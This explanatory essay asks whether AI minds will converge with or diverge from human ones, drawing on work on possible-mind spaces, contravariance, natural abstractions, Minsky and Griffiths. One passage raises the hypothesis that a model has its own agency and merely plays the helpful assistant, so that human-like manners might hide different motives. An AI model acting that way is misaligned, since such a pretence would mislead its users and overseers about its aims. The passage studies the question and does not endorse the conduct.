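# Will Artificial Intelligence Think Like Humans or Fill a Different Niche?

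## What would it mean for a machine to think like a human?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), philosophy and biology disagree about whether machine minds will come to resemble human minds as they become more capable. The two could arrive at similar traits or solutions from different starting points, which is called convergence, or they could grow apart, which is called divergence. Divergence can happen even when two systems perform equally well. The ways in which machines resemble people may affect whether the two compete for jobs, land or energy.

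Most of the machines in question are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, with adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the network does better at some task. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) defines a language model as a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text, mainly by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

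There is no single yes-or-no answer to whether a machine thinks like a human, partly because humans do not all think alike. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which approaches the problem through video games, borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which human behaviours have overlapping similarities but no one set of features common to all. A program that imitates one person may therefore behave unlike another. Behaviour that is clearly not human is often easier to recognise. The bigger difficulty is that a machine can resemble a person in one respect and differ greatly in another.

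### Five respects in which a machine can be like a person

A representation is the internal pattern a brain or network uses to encode something, such as an image or a word. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions that underlie people's judgements of which objects are similar. Some describe what an object is (animal-related, food-related) and others only how it looks (orange, long or thin). A carrot would score highly on several of these. A network that gave carrots, and most other objects, about the same scores as people do would have representations like ours.

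Method is the series of steps by which a system gets from a problem to an answer. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, describes running DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself to play Atari video games. It reached human level or better at many of them, but while it was learning Space Invaders, the gunship at the bottom of the screen flickered about uselessly for hours. People think of the game in terms of objects, movements and rules about what follows what, and Shanahan saw no such understanding in DQN. Its method therefore differed from a person's even though its scores were similar.

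In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) use cognitive scientists' distinction between weak equivalence, where two systems give the same answers, and strong equivalence, where they also reach those answers by a similar process. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so weak equivalence does not prove strong equivalence. Their example is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's behaviour in unfamiliar tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But its predictions often still match people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean. A person could hardly do the task without them. Richardson and colleagues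 think that requiring a machine to run the brain's own algorithm is too strict a standard for comparing brains with computers, so they look for coarser features of process, such as repeated trial and revision. Centaur falls short on that test too.

An ability profile is the pattern of what a system does well and badly across tasks. A pocket calculator has an extreme profile because it does long division better than any person and can do almost nothing else. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for comparing people with AI systems. It also warns that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines are likely to have cognitive processes that humans lack. A comparison that covers only human abilities would miss those processes.

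Motives are what a system tends to pursue, whether or not it experiences wanting. DQN pursued points because its designers set it up to, whereas a hungry animal pursues food because it will otherwise die. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) complained that fiction usually makes a future AI either benevolent or a psychopath that sees humans as rivals for resources. Both characters, he argued, draw heavily on the values of modern western society, so they are poor guides to what a mind without our biological history would pursue.

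Needs are the physical inputs a system requires, such as energy, land, food or chips. People need food and somewhere to live. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that chatbots run on racks of computers in data centres. Ecologists would put needs first. They use "niche" to mean the conditions and resources within which a species can persist, and the way it uses them.

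Likeness in one of these respects does not imply likeness in another. An exact software copy of somebody's mind, if anyone could make one, would share that person's representations, methods and motives but need electricity instead of food. A mouse in a barn thinks very little like the farmer but eats the same grain. In practice, some of the five may well go together. A network that learns from human writing could pick up human categories, mistakes and human-sounding aims together. But researchers have to establish that case by case, and a finding about representations does not show whether a machine's needs are like ours.

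"Alien" is as ambiguous as "human-like". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have used the word for machines with unfamiliar capabilities, for machines with strange goals, and for ideas that humans were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. The paper adds a stronger possibility: a model might use an internal distinction for which humans have no concept at all. It is not yet known whether any trained model does this. The paper also cautions that two networks trained separately could arrive at the same internal distinction and people might still be unable to say what it was, so similarity between machines does not show that they resemble humans.

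### The space of possible minds

Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, made an early attempt to think systematically about these questions in his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". This space includes every mind that could exist, and human minds are a small part of it. Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, reports that Sloman thinks it was largely ignored. Ball disagrees, because several leading AI researchers say it had a catalytic effect.

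Sloman started from the variety among systems. Infants differ from adults, chimpanzees differ from mice, and identical computers differ if they run different programs. He wanted researchers to classify systems by what they can and cannot do, and to give up looking for one great boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected the classification to have a complicated structure, with many breaks and "not two but many extremes". He was willing to include thermostats at the simple end, though hardly anyone would call them minds.

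Shanahan took up the phrase and listed what it covers: the animals that have lived on Earth, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, went further, equating minds with software and arguing that there are infinitely many. We can't tell from the size of the space alone where in it machines will end up.

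In his 2025 paper, Shanahan mapped possible minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. Language models were hard to place. Their command of language is very human-like, but in other ways he finds them more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, all of which have bodies and share an evolutionary history with us. Unlike any animal brain, a language model produces its output in separate steps, and an operator could stop it between two words for a year without changing what comes next. Shanahan had in mind chatbots of early 2024, without tools or long reasoning, and he himself calls the diagram philosophically problematic. A single axis of human-likeness also has to average over traits that can vary independently, such as a chatbot's prose, which is very human-like, and its needs, which are barely human-like.

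### One intelligence or many?

Sloman's picture fits badly with the common habit of treating intelligence as an amount, as when people ask how soon machines will have more of it than we do. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers across AI disagree about this, mostly without saying so. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Intelligence pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that no common scale exists.

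Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the realist view a formula in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is how well the agent does in that environment, and w is the environment's weight. Adding up the weighted scores over all environments gives one number, Υ, the agent's universal intelligence. A pluralist objects that adding the scores makes sense only if success in a desert and success at chess are quantities of the same thing.

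Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked. This works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where an animal does better to use landmarks. Pluralists conclude that the best way to navigate depends on the place. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is an outside observer's description, and that the ant has no such problem.

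More facts about ants would not settle this, and both views have problems. If every strategy that keeps a creature alive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, as Oldenburg and colleagues admit on the pluralists' behalf. Brock (2026) argues against the realists in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and notes that Legg and Hutter themselves collected some 70 definitions of it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people made useful thermometers long before they agreed on what heat was.

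Researchers who hold these two views interpret the same results in opposite ways. When GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, did well across many subjects in 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues considered it an early and incomplete general intelligence. Pluralists thought the network had absorbed enough statistical regularities from enough kinds of text to produce those results. Many researchers take a middle position, believing that one process underlies all intelligence but testing that idea one domain at a time.

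Realists need not expect convergence, and pluralists need not expect divergence. A realist can believe in one ideal standard and still expect brains and chips to approach it by different methods, because they work under different limits of time, memory and energy. A pluralist who thinks that environment shapes intelligence has some reason to expect human-like results from a machine whose whole environment is human writing.

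### Clusters and gaps

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) attempts some of the mapping that Sloman asked for. It borrows a technique from biology, where researchers plot organisms along a few dimensions to see which combinations of traits occur and which do not. The paper has three such maps. The first covers living things and constructs that mostly lack neurons, such as bacteria, slime moulds and lab-grown tissue. The second covers animals with nervous systems, robots and AI programs, and the third covers pairings of people with AI. On all three, known systems cluster together and large regions are empty.

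On the map, animals and machines differ most in agency, by which the paper means a system's capacity to keep itself going through its own activity. The formal definition uses viability, which is the system's distance from breakdown, such as running out of energy. If J is the viability a system can expect over some period and π is its rule for choosing actions, agency is |∂J/∂π|, or how much a change in the rule would change the system's prospects. The value is high for a mouse near a cat. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, because people can copy, pause or restart them without loss and because their objectives come from outside. A model's behaviour does affect its survival, since companies retire models that customers dislike, but the model does nothing to keep its own hardware running. Of the five respects, machines have become much more like us in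 ability but hardly at all in motives or needs.

Solé and colleagues give several reasons for the empty regions. Evolution works from what already exists, so it explores only a narrow set of designs, and it favours those that save energy and suit some way of life. Physical limits rule out other designs. Engineers build what their tools and habits make easy. Some of the dimensions also depend on each other, so certain combinations rarely arise. Little of this implies that the missing minds are impossible. On the map of people paired with AI, the region of rich conversation with a complex machine was largely empty until language models filled it. The maps also have no units. The researchers judged where to place each system relative to the others, and different axes might move the gaps.

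### What "left to develop freely" can mean

If engineers' habits explain some of the gaps, then it matters how much of a machine's character comes from its makers. Humans influence every machine's development, but the amount of influence varies greatly. The table is ordered from most influence to least.

| How the system develops | What people supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human text | The text, with its ideas and errors | The internal patterns that the network forms |
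| Tuned to act as an assistant | Examples and ratings of good replies | How the network produces such replies |
| Rewarded only for results | Problems and a check on the answers | The steps to the answer |
| Taught by self-play | The rules and what counts as winning | Strategy |
| Evolved | A simulated world and a means of copying | Structure, behaviour and sometimes goals |

The human text used to train a network contains the results of human thought but much less of the thinking that produced them. Richardson and colleagues observe that finished papers and published code seldom record the abandoned attempts behind them. On one account, which Pierucci and colleagues take from Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah, a network first learns to simulate many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If this is right, one can describe the assistant's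 aims in roughly human psychological terms. A rival hypothesis is that the underlying network has its own agency and merely plays the assistant. In that case, human-like manners would be weak evidence of human-like motives.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening behaviour that earns a reward. When the reward depends only on the result, the system can find its own way of achieving it. DQN learned this way from scratch, whereas today's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, start from a network already trained on a great deal of human writing. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's confidence in this approach to mid-2023, when a research project showed that pretrained models could learn to form their own chains of thought.

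In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, without human examples. Evolved systems are programs that copy themselves with random changes, so the versions that copy best become common. People still build the environment in which these programs compete.

The leading models of 2026 are trained with a combination of human text, tuning and rewards for results, so they offer only indirect evidence about how AI would develop without human influence. If one of them solves a problem as a person would, it may have found a method that any capable mind would find, or it may have learned the method from us. Self-taught game players and evolved programs make it easier to tell which explanation is right because they have no human examples to copy, though they operate in much simpler worlds than ours.

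## Why might any capable mind end up thinking like ours?

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that people could converse with intelligent extraterrestrials who were willing to cooperate, because aliens would think in similar ways to us. Aliens would share no ancestors with us and would never have read a human book, so if his reasons are good, they should apply to machines too. He called his arguments very weak, but set that worry aside for brevity.

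### Limited resources

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky argued that an animal can cope with these limits only if it can represent its situation and work on that representation. He thought a mind needs the concept of a thing to keep track of space and whatever fills it, and the concept of a goal to manage its time. He knew of no alternatives that would evolve as easily, so he expected aliens to have both concepts, along with some idea of cause.

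Suppose a scene has 50 features, each of which may be present or absent. These features can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so a creature that stored whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, and its experience would be useless. A creature that groups features into objects can recognise a wolf even when the weather is different.

Minsky considered the objection that aliens might take in whole scenes at once, without dividing them up, and replied that this would be too inefficient. A memory that works like a hologram makes it easy to tell whether one picture contains a copy of another, but very hard to tell whether two things in the picture stand in some particular relation. An animal also has to feed all of its brain, so it does better to reuse the same machinery on one part of a problem after another.

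Biology supplies a harder objection. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as flexible problem-solving and find it in cells and tissues that have no brain. When experimenters put flatworms in a barium solution, the worms' heads quickly disintegrate. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium by changing the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes. Minsky had refused to call coral reefs intelligent because evolution solved their problems very slowly, whereas intelligence is fast. That reasoning doesn't rule out intelligence in the flatworms, because their ancestors had never faced barium.

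Minsky could reply that he meant the ability to solve many kinds of hard new problems, such as those involved in building a spaceship, and that regrowing a head is too narrow an ability to count. He could say the same of DQN, which played Atari games well although Shanahan saw no sign that it understood objects. That reply would save his argument, but only for minds that can already do a wide range of what people do.

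### Simple ideas that every search finds

Minsky's other argument is that there are few simple ideas to find. He explored it with Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols one at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he set out to list all the possible tables and see what each machine did. They got through the first few thousand. Some machines just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over, which is a form of counting.

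Minsky supposed that machines would eventually turn up that count in a way similar to ordinary counting but not identical to it. But they would be so much more complicated that a mind would find ordinary counting many times before it found one of them. He called this the sparseness principle, meaning that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two tend to be identical. A short set of rules can have endless consequences, but there are few short sets of rules. Usually, no short set of rules produces a slightly altered version of one of those consequences.

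Arithmetic is his main example. If someone tries to leave out the number 4 and make 2 plus 2 equal 5, they have to treat 5 as even, then 7 and 9 as well, and they end up only giving the old numbers new names. If they instead decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals zero and 4 plus 5 equals 3, so this arithmetic doesn't work for counting sheep.

Minsky and Bobrow's choice of which machines were interesting hardly weakens the argument, even if a different sort of mind would have chosen others, because the machines they rejected did so little. A more serious weakness is that arithmetic is about the most favourable example possible. Minsky suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were isolated in the same way, but he did not work any of them out, and he conceded that sparseness has to fail at some point because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. The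 argument also assumes a search that tries simple things first. Evolution may well do that, but a neural network is large from the start of its training, so sparseness applies only if training also favours simple solutions.

Minsky also conceded that his arguments might hold only for relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. After that, their concerns might become unintelligible to us, and perhaps only their ways of accounting for time and space would still be familiar. A machine far more capable than people could therefore be very alien even if Minsky was right about everything else.

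### Apes, crows and octopuses

Biologists can compare animals that evolved intelligence separately. Ravens plan for the future, and crows count and use tools. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. The last common ancestor of crows and apes was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. The octopus lineage split from ours roughly 600 million years ago by common estimates, yet octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquarium tanks.

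Crows and apes are good evidence for convergence only if their common ancestor did not already have the brain circuits that make them clever. Neuroscientists argued for decades about whether it did. Harvey Karten mapped brain circuits in adult birds and concluded in 1969 that they were so similar to circuits in the mammalian neocortex (the layered outer part of the brain) that birds and mammals must both have inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded the opposite, because the bird and mammal structures grow from different regions.

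Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 did much to reconcile them. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives sensory signals through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, a second group combines them, and a third sends the result elsewhere. The researchers injected chick embryos with a chemical that labels newly formed cells to find out when each part of the circuit forms. The receiving neurons form first in one of the chick's circuits but after other neurons in the mouse's, which also grows from a different part of the embryonic brain. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mouse's order and another that develops in the chick's.

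*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which reduce activity, with mammals and reptiles. Many of their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged. The third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop.

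Evolution therefore seems to have produced similar circuits more than once, by different routes but with some of the same parts. Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on the studies, thinks Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's view. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns in bird brains that resemble those of the mammalian cortex, though only in the areas that handle the senses. Similar wiring is some reason to expect similar thinking, but the 2025 studies did not examine the steps a crow or an ape takes to solve a problem.

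Octopuses complicate this argument. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are only limited ways to build an intelligent brain among vertebrates, but that outside them "it's a wild west". An octopus has neurons, as we do, and some of its abilities have converged with those of vertebrates, but the structures it thinks with look nothing like ours.

People draw different conclusions from cases like these. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable, because evolution so often reaches the same solutions, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. Stephen Jay Gould had argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that rerunning the history of life would produce a different result. The philosopher Russell Powell defends part of Gould's case in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), arguing that lineages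 often evolve the same trait because they inherited the same developmental machinery, and that such repeats tell us little about how life would evolve on another planet. But Powell thinks cognition is one of the better candidates for an outcome that does not depend on historical accident.

I doubt this supports Conway Morris's conclusion about people in particular, because only one lineage has ever built a radio.

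All these animals also live on one planet, with the same gravity and daylight and the same need to find food and avoid predators. They share distant ancestors too, and even octopuses inherited neurons from the same source as we did. So they provide fewer independent cases than they first appear to. A machine shares no ancestors with them, so it could be a better test, provided its makers had not given it human answers to copy.

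### Hard tasks and few solutions

The known solutions to a problem may all look alike because no others are possible, or because no others have happened to arise. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, point out that a network trained on the problem should resemble a brain only if the problem itself rules out the alternatives. Their contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that can do a harder task are more likely to be alike.

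A network that only has to tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background could look for corners, measure the width of the top edge or check the brightness at one well-chosen spot. None of these methods would work for sorting real photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, seen from any angle and in any light, and far fewer approaches can do that task. Monkeys and people recognise objects under such conditions, so a network that can do it too is more likely to work the way their visual systems do.

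Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that can do the harder one can also do the easier one. This makes the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions true by definition, as they admit. But the remaining solutions need not be similar. If only two of a thousand solutions remain, they could still be as different as a helicopter and a balloon.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, set out to prove the missing step for certain neural networks. These networks process information in layers of units. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a simple linear conversion turns the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from differences of scale. Yamins and Nayebi proved that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and the units that the task relies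 on have a real effect on the next layer, then

share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the first network's earlier layer, and m is the fewest that a network of that design needs in that layer to do the task. Harder tasks have a larger m. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, then at least 80 have counterparts in the other network.

This still assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned. Another theorem shows that if two networks with no redundant units match at the last layer, then, with rare exceptions, they also match at the layer before, and so on back towards the input. This is because later layers would amplify any disagreement in an earlier one until the networks' outputs differed. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable when both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task.

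Nobody knows whether brains and real networks are minimal, or whether training tends to lead networks into the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the extra units in larger networks probably do useful work, because larger networks keep getting better at their tasks. They also speculate that evolution removes idle neurons to save energy. Real networks match only approximately, and errors can grow on the way back through the layers. If the error doubled at each of ten layers, the squared error in their guarantee would grow about a millionfold. They have not yet calculated the figures for real networks, so it is unclear how much likeness the theorem guarantees in practice. The theorem also requires closely matching outputs, not just equal scores, because two networks can get the same score while making different mistakes.

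The principle applies only to systems that can do the same task. People cannot play Go as well as the best programs, so human thinking is not one of the ways to play at that level. Machines that can do tasks people can't might come to think like each other without becoming more like us.

### Concepts that the world supplies

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, attributes convergence to the physical world. His natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out to test in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, that human concepts mostly capture this information, and that many kinds of minds will learn roughly the same concepts. For example, a container of gas has a vast number of molecules, but collisions scramble the details of their motion, so somebody across the room needs to know little more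 than the temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks trees and cars are natural concepts in much the same way.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal concepts. Alice's concept Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

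P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first line means that once Alice knows Λ, learning about one part gives her no further information about the other. The second means that she could work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two separate chunks of a gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and once you know that reading, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in the other.

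If Λ is natural and Bob's concept also accounts for everything that connects the two parts, then Λ must be a function of Bob's concept. This is because Λ can be determined from either part, which makes it one of the things that connect them. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. Natural concepts do not always exist, and in practice most are only approximate, but the theorem allows for small errors.

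The guarantee does not require Bob to think in terms of temperature. He could meet the conditions by memorising the state of every molecule in one chunk, and anyone could then calculate the temperature from his records. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a natural concept is the smallest one that meets the conditions, so a system with limited room for information will often end up using it. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it. It resembles Minsky's argument from limited resources.

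Differences between human cultures complicate this idea. One commenter on Wentworth's post described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by picturing how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves against the stars. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding this, and the navigators had as much trouble with bird's-eye maps, although both groups had the same kind of brain and sailed on the same planet. Wentworth accepts that people with different needs may use different concepts from the same available set. A tribe on an equatorial island, for example, may never have a concept of snow. But he claims that natural concepts are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have two slightly different ones.

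A machine with different needs might then end up with very different concepts. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) makes the related point that an abstraction's quality depends on the questions it is used to answer. Another commenter thought "tree" was more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", which probably owes a lot to our evolved social instincts. If so, a machine could share our concepts of physical objects and still lack many of the concepts we use to judge each other.

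### What the arguments predict

Language models are poor evidence for any of this because, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues, they imitate the compressed model of the world that people have put into text, not the world itself. Networks trained on photographs have a milder version of the same problem. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) acknowledges the rival explanation that these networks resemble brains because both deal with similar images and tasks, and because engineers build some brain-like features into the networks. Tests that vary the task, data and design separately would help decide between these explanations.

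The arguments also lead to different predictions. Contravariance applies to systems that do the same hard task, whereas natural abstractions should appear even in systems with different tasks, as long as those systems deal with the same parts of the world. None of the arguments gives much reason to expect other minds to have human motives or needs. Minsky expected aliens to have goals, but his reasoning doesn't determine which ones.

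| Argument | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | Broadly capable systems represent objects, causes and goals, even without human examples | A system that solves many kinds of new problem without representing them |
| Sparseness | Systems that develop separately share arithmetic and other very simple ideas | A simple system of counting that works but differs from ours |
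| Convergent evolution | Unrelated systems facing similar demands develop similar abilities, and sometimes similar circuits | Similar demands regularly producing very different abilities |
| Contravariance | Systems that succeed at the same task are more alike when the task is harder | Likeness that stays the same or falls as the task gets harder |
| Natural abstractions | Systems with different designs and tasks share many concepts of the physical world | Systems that predict the same things equally well but rarely share concepts |

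## Why might machine minds turn out different?

Machine minds might differ from human ones because they could take a huge number of forms, they work under different limits, they have no living body, and they come about in a different way. These reasons are not equally strong, and the best-known argument, which is based on the number of possible minds, is incomplete.

### A vast space of designs

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that asking what AIs will be like is a trick question, because the term "AI" covers too many possible designs to describe as one kind. Humans resemble each other because we are one sexually reproducing species with one brain design. Any two AI designs, he wrote, might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share some ancient molecular machinery.

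He illustrated this with minds whose full description fits in a trillion bits or less. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, a number with some 300 billion digits. Each one is a chance for a claim that all minds do something to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does it to be true.

Some claims hold for all of them anyway. No program of any length can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases by speaking only of logically consistent properties. The larger gap is between the minds that could exist and the ones that anybody will build. Nearly all possible texts of a million letters are gibberish, but nearly all published books make sense, because writers do not pick letters at random. If P(m) is the chance that some way of building machines produces mind m, then

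chance of a human-like mind = Σ P(m), added up over the human-like minds

No training method makes every possible mind equally likely, so the share of possible minds that are human-like does not give the chance that a trained machine will have one. Yudkowsky drew a fairly modest conclusion, that people should not generalise about all minds or predict a machine's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place. Concluding that real machines will be alien requires a further premise about how training searches the space of possible minds.

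In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram describes an even larger space, since he thinks swirling weather performs computations as sophisticated as a brain's. But he sees technology as selecting whatever can serve human purposes, which would narrow the search a great deal. Machines selected for usefulness need not be much like us, though, as pocket calculators show.

### Limited time

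*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) starts from a better premise, that a mind's intelligence depends on the problems it has to solve. Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, argues that humans face particular problems because we have short lives, one brain each, and no way to copy its contents to anyone else. Machines that escape these limits face different problems, so he expects them to have a different kind of intelligence. Minsky also reasoned from limits, but he assumed that aliens would share ours.

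Limited time explains why people learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn. Even a whole life spent learning would provide less than a million hours of experience. Griffiths also uses the length of life to explain childhood. Exploring is most valuable when you have many years left to use what you find, so it makes sense to explore when young and rely on what you know when old.

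Learning from little data requires good inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A newborn gazelle can run within hours because evolution has already given it most of what it needs to do so. Engineers can often collect more data instead of building in better biases. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's site, Preposterous Universe, he put the usual range for language models at 5,000 to 50,000 years, compared with about five for a child.

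A machine that trains on many lifetimes' worth of text isn't limited to one lifetime's data, but it may still have little data to learn from after training. Particle physicists and cosmologists have little data on some questions, and a new user will give up on a program that takes months to learn their habits. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so quick learning, which Griffiths treats as a typically human trait, can also come from a huge amount of earlier reading. Griffiths himself compares evolution to training on a large dataset before birth. But Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks.

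Engineers can also put the limit back on purpose. In one form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, they look for a network's best starting settings, θ, by minimising

L(θ) = Σ L_t(φ_t), where φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

Here L_t is the network's error on task t, and φ_t is its settings after one learning step of size α on that task. The sum is smallest when one step from θ is enough to do fairly well on each task. Learning one task corresponds to a lifetime, and the search for θ corresponds to evolution. Griffiths's laboratory has used this method to help networks learn languages from less data. He expects networks with more human-like biases to find more human-like solutions, which would make the networks easier to understand but less likely to find something people would overlook.

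### Limited computation

A person cannot add a second brain when a problem gets hard. Griffiths thinks this is why we use rules of thumb and break problems into parts. The usual definition of a rational choice is the action a with the best expected result. For a thinker with limited resources, he uses a different definition, in which the thing to choose is a computation c:

maximise over c: [max over a of E_c(u | a)] − cost(c)

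How good an action's result looks depends on the computation done to evaluate it. Somebody choosing a restaurant might compare three menus and stop, because reading a fourth would probably not improve dinner enough to be worth the effort. On this account, shortcuts like this make people impressively efficient but also cause many of the errors that psychologists study.

The Rubik's cube shows how solutions can change when computing power is plentiful. Researchers used a great deal of computer time to establish that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Go experts have likewise called some moves by AI programs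 alien because they could not see what goal the moves served. Griffiths attributes this to the moves slightly improving the chance of winning many steps later without serving any nearer goal.

He argues that a system with enough computation would never need subgoals, since it could plan all the way to the end. For most problems, however, no machine will have enough. A task that takes 20 steps, with ten options at each, has 100 billion billion possible plans. If a planner can split the task into four stages of five steps, it has only 400,000 plans to check. A computer a billion times faster than a person could look just nine steps further ahead by brute force. More hardware lets a machine handle longer tasks before it needs shortcuts, but it will still need them for most problems.

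Machines have other limits. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) points out that all software depends on hardware for memory, communication and processing, and physics restricts all three. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that language models give implausible answers when a task exceeds their capacity, rather as people do when they have too much to keep in mind. Computing also costs money. According to *Less is More* (2025), the brain's limited energy supply restricts how much a person can hold in mind at once, while language models seem fast because they use a lot of resources in parallel, after training that can last weeks. Cost gives engineers a reason to copy the brain's efficient methods, as *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) recommends.

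Minsky was probably right that any mind will need shortcuts. But Griffiths's argument is a good reason to expect machines' shortcuts to differ from ours, because the relative scarcity of memory, calculation and speed is different in a brain and in a data centre. For example, a machine can keep details that a person, who can hold only a few things in mind, has to summarise early.

### Limited communication

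Griffiths traces language and teaching to the fact that people cannot copy what they know directly into another mind. Teachers choose good examples because pupils have little time. Writing preserves knowledge beyond a single lifetime, and dividing up work lets each member of a group learn a narrower subject in more depth. If a tiger kills someone, everything that person had learned about tigers is lost unless they told someone. For a machine that had already sent its experience to another copy of itself, being destroyed might not matter much.

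Griffiths compares this accumulation of knowledge to an algorithm called a particle filter. Each person holds one hypothesis, and the next generation is more likely to learn from people whose hypotheses explained the evidence well. If the comparison holds, the mix of beliefs in the population comes to match the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, even though nobody has calculated them.

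One machine can copy another's learned settings without any teaching, so the need to teach is the limit that machines escape most completely. But copying works only between machines with the same design. Two companies' models generally cannot exchange settings, because the same number has a different role in each network, so they have to send messages when they work together. Pachocki's essay describes reasoning models that collaborate with people and with each other. Such models need a common language, even if copies of the same model could do without one.

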